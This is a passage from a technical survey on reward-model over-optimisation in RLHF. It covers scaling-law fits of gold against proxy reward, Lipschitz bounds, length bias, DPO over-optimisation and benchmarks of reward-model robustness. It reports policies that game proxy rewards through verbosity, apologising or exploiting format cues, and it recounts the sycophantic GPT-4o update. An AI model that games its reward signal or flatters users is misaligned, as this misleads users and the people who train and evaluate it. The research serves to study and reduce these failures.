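The coefficients α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, but the first, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The second has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near the start of training. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, though no formula they tried fitted it well.

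The best-of-n curve has derivative α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve has derivative α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with height β exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

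The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so the ones below are illustrative.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold gain at the peak | KL where the gain is zero again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.24 | 20 nats | 1.08 | 148 nats |

A divergence of 4 nats corresponds to n = 147. The reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to β because β appears inside an exponential. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak from 20 nats to 35, so a developer would need a precise estimate of β to know when to stop training.

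Larger proxies did better, and with reinforcement learning β fell steadily as proxy size increased, while α hardly changed. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons greatly improved gold reward, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

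A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner, but at a given KL divergence, gold reward was no higher and the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. If a developer divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the gold gain increases by βd log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same and the stages' distances sum to d. In the example above, at d = 4.5, going from one stage to two adds about 0.75, and going from two to four adds the same again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

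### Comparing the curves with the bounds

If the gold reward model stands in for the true reward, the transport bound limits the gap between proxy gain and gold gain to L × W1. A small L limits how fast the two rewards can separate as responses change, but they can still separate, and the true reward can still fall if the policy keeps moving.

The bound also implies that L is at least the measured gap divided by W1, but Gao and colleagues recorded KL divergence, which does not determine W1. In best-of-n sampling, if no two responses tie on proxy score, the total variation distance from the reference policy is 0.96 at n = 147 and 0.9998 at n = 60,000. The KL divergence rises from 4 to 10 nats between those points, yet almost no additional probability moves away from the reference policy. Instead, the probability that had already moved goes to different responses. These could be close paraphrases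 of the earlier choices or completely different answers, and the KL divergence would be the same.

KL divergence isn't comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert says reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL as best-of-n for a similar curve. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

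The sub-Gaussian bound is easier to compare with the curves because it is also a function of d. It limits the gap to s√2 × d, where s is the scale of the reward error under the reference policy. If the proxy gain for the illustrative best-of-n curve is 1.2d, the gap is 0.2d + 0.25d², so s must be at least 0.32 at 1 nat, 0.49 at 4 nats and 0.67 at 9 nats. Because s is fixed, an estimate based on the gap early in a run can be much too small to bound the gap later.

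The fitted formulas cannot hold for all d, because both predict that the gold reward falls without limit as d grows, and a finite set of texts has a lowest gold score. As n increases, best-of-n converges on the response with the highest proxy score, so the gold reward stops changing.

Not every imperfect proxy makes true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a constant offset between proxy and true reward, for which L = 0. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

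Independent noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. If the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise to it, the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain. When the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, that fraction is two thirds, however strong the optimisation. In their 2022 preprint, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In the published version of 2023, they kept only the analysis of noise.

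### Smooth errors and narrow errors

The error in the length example is smooth. Suppose a proxy adds 0.002 for every token and length does not affect the true reward. The error's Lipschitz constant is then only 0.002 per token edit, but a policy that lengthens its answers from 200 tokens to 700 gains 1.0 of proxy reward and no true reward.

Suppose instead that the error is narrow, and the proxy is right except that it adds 1.0 to any answer containing a certain harmless three-token phrase. The reference policy uses this phrase 3.7 times in a million. Changing one token of the phrase removes the whole bonus, so the error's Lipschitz constant is 1 per token edit, 500 times larger than in the previous case.

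The two errors can still produce the same point on a curve of reward against KL. In the table, both policies are the closed-form optimum at λ = 0.04, and the true reward is constant. Answer lengths under the reference policy are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and adding the phrase does not change the rest of the answer.

| | Bonus for length | Bonus for a phrase |
|---|---|---|
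| Proxy gain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True gain | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 12.5 nats | 12.5 nats |
| Average token edits | At least 500 | 3 |
| L per token edit | 0.002 | 1 |

The true reward stays level in these examples, but it falls if the responses with inflated scores are also worse. If each extra token lowers the true reward by 0.001 while still raising the proxy reward by 0.002, the longer answers lose 0.5 in true reward, and L is still only 0.003.

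The two cases differ more at weaker optimisation. At λ = 0.08 both gaps are 0.5, but at λ = 0.16 the length bonus produces a gap of 0.25 and the phrase a gap of only 0.002. The gap from a smooth error therefore appears early and grows gradually, while a narrow error can go unnoticed until the policy starts to exploit it and the gap jumps.

The curves in Gao and colleagues' experiment average over many prompts, so their smoothness doesn't show that the errors were smooth. Abrupt changes at different points for different prompts would also average out to a smooth curve. The results for their sample of answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", are far from smooth. The gold score of the selected answer falls from 0.48 at n = 10 to −0.34 at n = 100, then rises to 0.55 at n = 30,000.

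Best-of-n limits how rare the errors can be. The phrase in the example would appear in 0.4% of samples of 1,000 responses and in 20% of samples of 60,000. If gold reward starts to fall when n is 150, the inflated responses must together make up about one in 150 of the reference policy's responses, or not much less, though they could still come from many separate narrow errors that are each rare.

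### Length bias

Length is the best-documented candidate for a smooth error. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) investigated the correlation between length and reward in RLHF. *ODIN* (2024) cites this work when it calls verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice, where answers become longer and look more detailed but are no better.

As a remedy, *ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output in reinforcement learning. The experiments compared answers of similar length, because automatic judges also tend to favour longer ones. At a given length, policies trained on the quality output scored higher than those trained with alternatives such as length penalties and a cap on the reward, even though the alternatives had a larger tuning budget. The result held for PPO and ReMax, another reinforcement-learning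 algorithm.

This is good evidence that part of the proxy error is a broad trend with length. If the error consisted only of isolated narrow regions, removing a single trend should not have helped much. The result does not show how much error remains in the quality output, or what kind of error it is.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment methods such as DPO also over-optimise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of λ and three methods: DPO, IPO (which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed margin) and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss). They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

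For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well.

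Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons covering so little of the space of responses. Their simplest example has three responses and two comparisons, one in which the first response beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy splits its probability evenly between these two, but it is equally low when nearly all the probability goes to the third response, which appears in neither comparison. The offset between groups in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' construction relies on the same kind of gap in the data.

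If DPO's implicit reward is L-Lipschitz and the three responses lie within a distance δ of each other, training can change the odds between any two of them by a factor of at most exp(Lδ/λ). With Lδ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this limit is 7.4, so training cannot move nearly all the probability to the third response unless the reference policy already favoured it. The Lipschitz condition does not prevent this shift if the third response is far away, and the DPO loss does not enforce the condition.

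Rafailov and colleagues also ran the most useful test I know of for separating length from other errors. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length, and it still over-optimised, perhaps more than without the penalty. They then found that length alone predicted the implicit reward best for small models and for policies that had stayed close to the reference policy, and less well at the larger divergences, where performance was falling.

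So a smooth length bias is real but not the whole cause. The rest could be narrow errors, or smooth errors in features other than length, such as tone or format. Distinguishing these would require measuring how the reward error changes between neighbouring responses, which this experiment did not do.

The steepness of a reward model's error depends on how the distance between responses is measured. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to exploit this by apologising, until training collapsed. An apology takes only a few tokens, so the error is steep if distance is measured in token edits. The same error might look smooth under an embedding that is sensitive to tone, because it could place apologetic and ordinary answers far apart.

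### Newer models and training methods

Gold scores also rise and then fall with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of written criteria, and tested policies on questions from outside the training distribution. In the medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science experiment, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

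Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that write a verdict on two stories instead of giving each a score. Some judges wrote their reasoning first, and others answered directly. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes on stories. The proxy judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on the gold judge's verdicts. Each proxy judge then supplied preferences for online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

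At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with direct judges reached a higher gold rating. With judge and policy both at four billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size was rated 542.

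The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that accuracy on a fixed set of texts does not reliably predict the outcome of optimisation, which is also why a small RMS error is insufficient in Proposition 4. The results cannot be compared with L × W1, because Raychev and colleagues fitted proxy and gold ratings separately and the two scales have no common unit. A judge that only answers "A" or "B" also has no reward score whose smoothness one could measure.

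A larger gold model appears in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. Their theory treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Any policy's expected gold gain is then at most

σ√(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

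where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part is the sub-Gaussian bound again. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows like √log(pM).

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, against 80.3% for √M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy hardly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly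 better. The trend also held when noisy preferences changed a third of the labels.

If the law holds, doubling the data justifies a KL budget only about 0.7 nats larger. The independence assumption is nearly the opposite of a Lipschitz condition, because it means that a comparison gives no information about similar responses. Real proxies must generalise between similar texts, or they would have gained nothing on new prompts. The theory accounts for this only through p, which nobody has measured, so the good fit supports the growth rate but not the theory's explanation of it.

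These newer studies provide little evidence about very large policies. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of up to eight billion parameters, only slightly larger than Gao and colleagues' six billion, and the largest runs reported in *Rubric Dropout* are also at eight billion. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy.

### What gold reward models leave out

The reward error has two parts:

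r̃ − r* = (r̃ − gold) + (gold − r*).

Experiments with a gold reward model measure only the first part. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and add that errors may be correlated between reward models.

The proxy's errors almost inevitably correlate with the gold model's, since the proxy learns from the gold model's labels. Suppose the gold model gives a bonus of 0.002 per token that the true reward doesn't, and the proxy copies it perfectly. When answers grow from 200 to 700 tokens, both scores rise by 1.0 and the experiment looks like a complete success, although the true reward hasn't changed. The measured error (proxy minus gold) has a Lipschitz constant of 0 with respect to length, while the real error (proxy minus true reward) has a constant of 0.002 per token.

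A gold model can also make mistakes that the proxy does not share. At n = 10, the selected answer to the riddle was "A sponge", which is correct, but the gold model gave it 0.48 and gave an answer about potholes 0.55. A fall in gold reward could therefore sometimes reflect the gold model's mistakes on unusual responses. Raychev and colleagues are cautious about their gold judge. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this does not establish that it can judge stories from a heavily optimised policy. When they repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, the result was inconclusive.

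Lambert describes an alternative that avoids a gold model. Anthropic researchers split their human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. This detects errors that come from the particular sample of comparisons, but misses any rater bias present in both halves.

Lambert also recounts a case in which real users shared the proxy's error. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was extremely sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Offline tests had looked good, and users in a trial had preferred the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy. A gold reward model trained on the same users' preferences would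 probably have scored the update highly too.

The gold-model design still works for comparisons under a fixed target, such as testing whether a larger proxy or more data delays the peak in gold reward. It is a much less reliable guide to how far a developer can safely optimise, because the true reward may already be falling while the gold reward is still rising.

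## How reward models respond to small changes of text

To measure how sharply the reward error changes between similar responses, researchers edit a response slightly and score it again. Curves of gold reward against KL divergence show how large the error becomes during optimisation, but not how sharply it changes. Most of these researchers are looking for faults in reward models and don't mention Lipschitz constants, but their results limit the possible values of the constants in the theorems.

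### The score-change ratio

For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt x, the score-change ratio is

|r̃(x, y) − r̃(x, y′)| / distance(y, y′).

The reward model's Lipschitz constant with respect to the response is the largest ratio of the change in reward to the distance between two responses, taken over all pairs, so the ratio measured for any pair is a lower bound on it.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model with eight billion parameters scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and scored 4.47. The third repeats the mistake, adds seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66.

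| Pair | Change in score | Word edits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and short wrong answer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Short wrong answer and long wrong answer | 0.19 | 7 | 0.027 |
| Correct answer and long wrong answer | 0.18 | 8 | 0.023 |

The reward model is too smooth on these three answers, because its score barely changes at the word "entanglement", where the true reward should drop. If the true reward drops there by one point on the model's scale, the reward error rises by 0.99 over a single word, more than thirty times the largest ratio in the table.

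Small differences in score also affect a policy. At λ = 0.05, a lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the long wrong answer over the correct one by 37.

### Choosing the distance

Under edit distance, the true reward changes sharply with an added "not" or, as in the dosage example, an extra zero, so an accurate reward model must also have a large Lipschitz constant. The difference between the two rewards can still have a small Lipschitz constant, but only if the reward model's score changes by about as much as the true reward at every such edit.

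A distance based on meaning would put the two doses far apart and paraphrases close together. The true reward might then be smooth, but even a small difference between the reward model's scores for two paraphrases would imply a large Lipschitz constant for the model. If the paraphrases are 0.01 apart and their scores differ by 0.1, the constant is at least 10.

Two answers with exactly the same meaning and equally good style have the same true reward, so any difference between their scores is a difference in reward error. Testing a reward model on paraphrases therefore gives a lower bound on the error's Lipschitz constant without access to the true reward, which the transport bound seemed to require.

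In practice, similarity of meaning has to be measured with an embedding network, and embeddings separate paraphrases from near-opposites poorly. For some of its rewrites, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the new text and the original. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of similar questions that need different answers, with similarities between 0.75 and 0.9. In one pair, the first question asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the second asks for those in additive models. The two papers used different networks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a similarity of 0.8 evidently does not establish that two texts mean the same.

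Some theory weakens the Lipschitz condition rather than changing how distance is measured. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) assumes that the reward is Hölder continuous in the embedding, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition, while a smaller α allows the reward to be much steeper between close neighbours. For example, with α = 0.5 and L = 1, two texts 0.01 apart may differ in reward by 0.1, which is ten times the distance between them.

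Redefining the distance so that paraphrases and answers with a changed dose both count as far apart would lower the Lipschitz constant L. But it would also increase the Wasserstein distance W1 whenever the policy merely reworded an answer, so the bound, which depends on L × W1, would not necessarily tighten.

### Rewriting without changing the meaning

Wu and colleagues rewrote examples from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. They used 28 kinds of rewriting that should not change the ranking, and tested ten of the leading models of December 2024. Seven of these output a score and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The other three are language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that pick one of the two answers. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after rewriting for three scoring models and for Skywork-Critic,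 which picks an answer.

| Rewriting | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Five translations into Spanish and back | 90 → 75 | 88 → 74 | 83 → 70 | 92 → 79 |
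| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |

A fall from 91% to 75% means at least 16% of the pairs changed order. When a pair changes order, at least one of the two scores must have moved by more than half the original gap between them. If that gap was 1.0 and each paraphrase lies within 0.05 of its original, the Lipschitz constant is at least 10.

Answer formatting explains the last row. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, scores fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones, so some of the original 95% came from recognising the format. InternLM2 was unaffected, so not every reward model has this fault.

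Accuracy understates how much the scores move, because the ranking stays the same if both scores shift together or the gap between them is wide. Wu and colleagues found large changes in score even under rewrites that barely lowered accuracy. Appending meaningless phrases to the prompts and answers also raised the accuracy of QRM, another of the eight-billion-parameter models, from 71% to 83%. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites. Deliberately misleading rewrites lowered accuracy more than innocent ones did, in many cases to below 50%.

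Some of the lost accuracy comes from errors in the automatic rewrites. Wu and colleagues checked only a small part of the rewrites by hand, and some rewrites change the meaning. For example, converting one answer to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Many rewrites also change the prompt, so the results don't measure smoothness in the response alone.

### Subtle errors and changes of style

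Rewriting tests measure whether scores change when they should not, and *RM-Bench* also measures whether they change when they should. For most of its pairs, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both a correct answer and one with a subtle error. They produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. They tested nearly 40 reward models on chat, mathematics, code and safety.

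| Reward model | Better answer is more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. In those cases, its accuracy was 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

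These results contain both kinds of error from the earlier comparison of a length bonus with a rewarded phrase. Short chat answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones more than 350, so a preference for detail is spread over hundreds of token edits and can have a tiny Lipschitz constant per token. When the reward model misses a factual error, the gap between its score and the true reward changes steeply, because the true reward falls over a few words while the score stays level. Smoothing the reward model does not reduce this second kind of error and may increase it.

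Shen and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in 2023. Their seven-billion-parameter reward models had to match each of two similar instructions with its own answer. The models chose the right answer for an instruction 53.6% of the time and the right instruction for an answer 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The human score was about 82%, but it came from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples.

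Newer reward models still have such gaps. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a sound answer and one that exploits a known weakness. On average, they preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. But when the worse answer differed by omitting expressions of uncertainty, one three-billion-parameter model preferred the sound answer in only 21% of pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most categories.

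### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use general language models as judges in place of a trained reward model, and these judges' verdicts also depend on wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges from six providers 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction passed the study's threshold for a practically meaningful effect. Within a model family, size did not predict stability.

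*JudgeSense* compares this agreement with how often a judge agrees with itself on an identical prompt. The comparison matters because many judges sample their verdicts at random and can give the same text two different scores. The score-change ratio then divides a positive score difference by a text distance of zero, so the ratio makes sense only for the judge's average score over many verdicts.

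The format of a judge's answer also affects its verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges' relative preferences are often consistent while their absolute ratings are not. In its own example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

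RLHF depends mainly on relative preferences between responses. If rewording the judge's instruction raises every response's score by the same amount, the shift cancels in the closed-form policy, so tests that reword only the instruction can overstate the harm to a policy. Rewriting a single response changes its score relative to the others, and that change does not cancel.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reworded the task description for a fixed recording of a robot's movements. Many general-purpose vision-language models changed their judgement of the recording. Models trained specifically as reward models were much more stable, and greater size alone was not enough to make a model stable. Some models were stable under rewording but systematically wrong.

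A reward model's scores can be stable because the model ignores the content of the answer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which score reasoning step by step, with edits that rephrase a step or make it wordier or more concise. These edits alone cannot identify a model that ignores content. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) addresses this problem by pairing edits that reverse an answer's meaning with edits to its wording, format or length. A good judge should reverse its verdict after the first kind of edit but not the second.

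### What sampled ratios establish

All these tests give lower bounds on a local Lipschitz constant at the texts tested. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token answer has about ten million neighbours that differ from it by one token. A few dozen rewrites leave nearly all of them untested, so they would probably miss a narrow error such as a bonus for one rare phrase. An upper bound requires a proof about the network's architecture.

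Studies that measure the ratio of reward change to input change sometimes claim more than their samples support. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measured this ratio for reward functions that score images. It treats the largest values, which ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0025, as estimates of the Lipschitz constant and concludes that reward functions in this setting are Lipschitz in general. But the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The sample also came from a model before fine-tuning, so it may not cover the unusual outputs that optimisation moves a policy towards.

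For text, *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between scores by the distance between hidden states, the vectors inside a network. It reports an average ratio of 0.3331 for a standard process reward model and 0.2741 for one trained to give more consistent scores from step to step. The largest ratio could be much higher than the average. If the hidden states come from the reward model itself and a final linear layer turns them into scores, the ratio also cannot exceed the size of that layer's weights. It would then stay within that limit even if the earlier layers sent two paraphrases to distant vectors, because it does not measure how those layers respond to changes of text.

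Zhang and colleagues compare successive steps of one solution rather than two versions of a finished answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) works at a finer scale, penalizing the squared difference between the scores at adjacent tokens. Most tokens add little information, so the penalty removes noise. The paper acknowledges that smoothness may reduce accuracy at informative tokens. For example, the score should change noticeably at "not", but the penalty discourages this.

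### Training for consistency

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. A language model paraphrased each response y in the training data as ỹ, and training minimised the average of

(r̃(x, y) − s)² + α(r̃(x, y) − r̃(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating and α, usually 10, is the weight on consistency. A third model saw the same paraphrases as ordinary extra training examples, without the consistency term. Its losses of accuracy under rewriting mostly fell between those of the other two.

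| RewardBench category | Standard training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Consistency training reduced the accuracy lost to rewriting in every category, and by about half for both kinds of chat. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and on safety the trained model was less accurate even on rewritten texts. The training also helped with kinds of rewriting it had not included, such as typing errors. Oddly, for paraphrases themselves, the loss barely fell on difficult chat, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and rose on reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5.

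The consistency term lowers the average squared change in score over the paraphrases in the training data, so it does not impose a Lipschitz constant. A model could reduce the term to zero by giving every answer the same score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this by combining pairs that differ only in style, which the model must treat as ties, with pairs that differ in quality, which it must rank correctly.

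Paraphrase training also does not correct errors that depend on content. The reward model that favoured apologies in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* could give every paraphrase of an apology the same score and still reward apologising.

### Effects on the trained policy

There is only limited evidence that robustness to rewriting reduces over-optimisation. Wu and colleagues provide the most direct test. They used their standard and consistent reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, and in a second experiment fine-tuned the policy on responses picked this way. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the consistent model's results had the higher win rate in every setting, up to 59%. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure is based on 100 to 250 pairs, so 52% is indistinguishable from an even split.

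In reinforcement learning, halving every score halves the Lipschitz constant and has the same effect on the closed-form policy as doubling λ. A smoother reward model could therefore seem to prevent over-optimisation only because the policy was optimised less. Wu and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because it uses best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. The consistent model chose better answers at n = 64, but this was the only strength of optimisation tested (about 3.2 nats), so the comparison does not show whether true reward would peak later or fall more slowly.

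Shen and colleagues report that RLHF with a more consistent reward model produced more useful responses. They define consistency as the reward model's ability to match instructions with answers, and their methods raised it only from 53.6% to 57.3% and from 49.4% to 54.1%. One of the methods smooths the reward directly by averaging a response's score with those of very similar training examples. Removing that step lowered consistency by less than one percentage point.

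Zhang and colleagues claim that their smoother process reward model, combined with an automatic check of the final answer, matched other methods trained on 50,100 examples while using only 2,500. The automatic check limits what a policy can gain by exploiting the reward model, so the result is stronger evidence of faster learning than of protection against over-optimisation.

*RM-Bench* correlates reward models' accuracy on its benchmark with how well policies trained on them with PPO perform on later tasks, without intervening on either. Across four reward models, the correlation was r = 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The abstract calls the relationship strong, which somewhat overstates the evidence from only four reward models.

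Accuracy on text from models other than the policy may also be the wrong thing to measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on such text but low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. It also found that true reward rose more when scores varied more across the initial policy's responses. Consistency training could therefore slow learning if it shrinks useful differences in score along with spurious ones.

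Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would involve training reward models that differ only in the weight α, optimising a policy against each, and plotting gold reward at matched KL divergences.

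## What can be proved about the smoothness of transformers

Scoring edited answers can give a lower bound on a reward model's Lipschitz constant, but an upper bound requires a proof about the network. Reward models and policies are both transformers, so nearly the same proof would work for both. A transformer represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The usual proof bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiplies these bounds together. For standard transformers, this gives either no finite bound or one far too large to use.

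### Multiplying the layers

If one layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the next has a constant of 2, a change in the input can grow threefold and then twofold, so the constant of the pair is at most 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives the resulting bound for simple networks, which is the product of these values over all layers.

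The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants grows exponentially with depth. Twenty-four layers with a constant of 2 each give 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If rewards run from −10 to 10, this constant limits the difference in reward between two texts only if their embeddings are within about a millionth of each other. The embeddings of different tokens are normally much further apart.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For 24 such layers, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about 17 million. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks,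 so nobody expects a fast, exact method that works for all of them.

Transformers add the output of each block to its input, giving x + h(x). If h has Lipschitz constant L, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses this rule to bound the map from word embeddings to next-token scores. A 12-layer transformer has 24 of these additions, since each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Even if every block has a constant of 1, the bound is 2^24, or about 17 million. The additions would reach this bound if every block returned its input unchanged, because each one would then double every vector.

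### Why attention has no global constant

The product requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and Kim and colleagues prove that standard self-attention does not have one. Self-attention scores each token's vector against other tokens' vectors using dot products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of the vectors.

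In the simplest case of the proof, each vector is a single number. Take three tokens with values 0, R and −R, and consider the output of the first:

1. Its scores are its own value times each of the three values. Its own value is 0, so all the scores are 0, the weights are equal, and the output is the plain average, which is 0.
2. If its value rises slightly to t, the scores become t², tR and −tR. Weight moves from −R to R, and it moves faster when R is larger.
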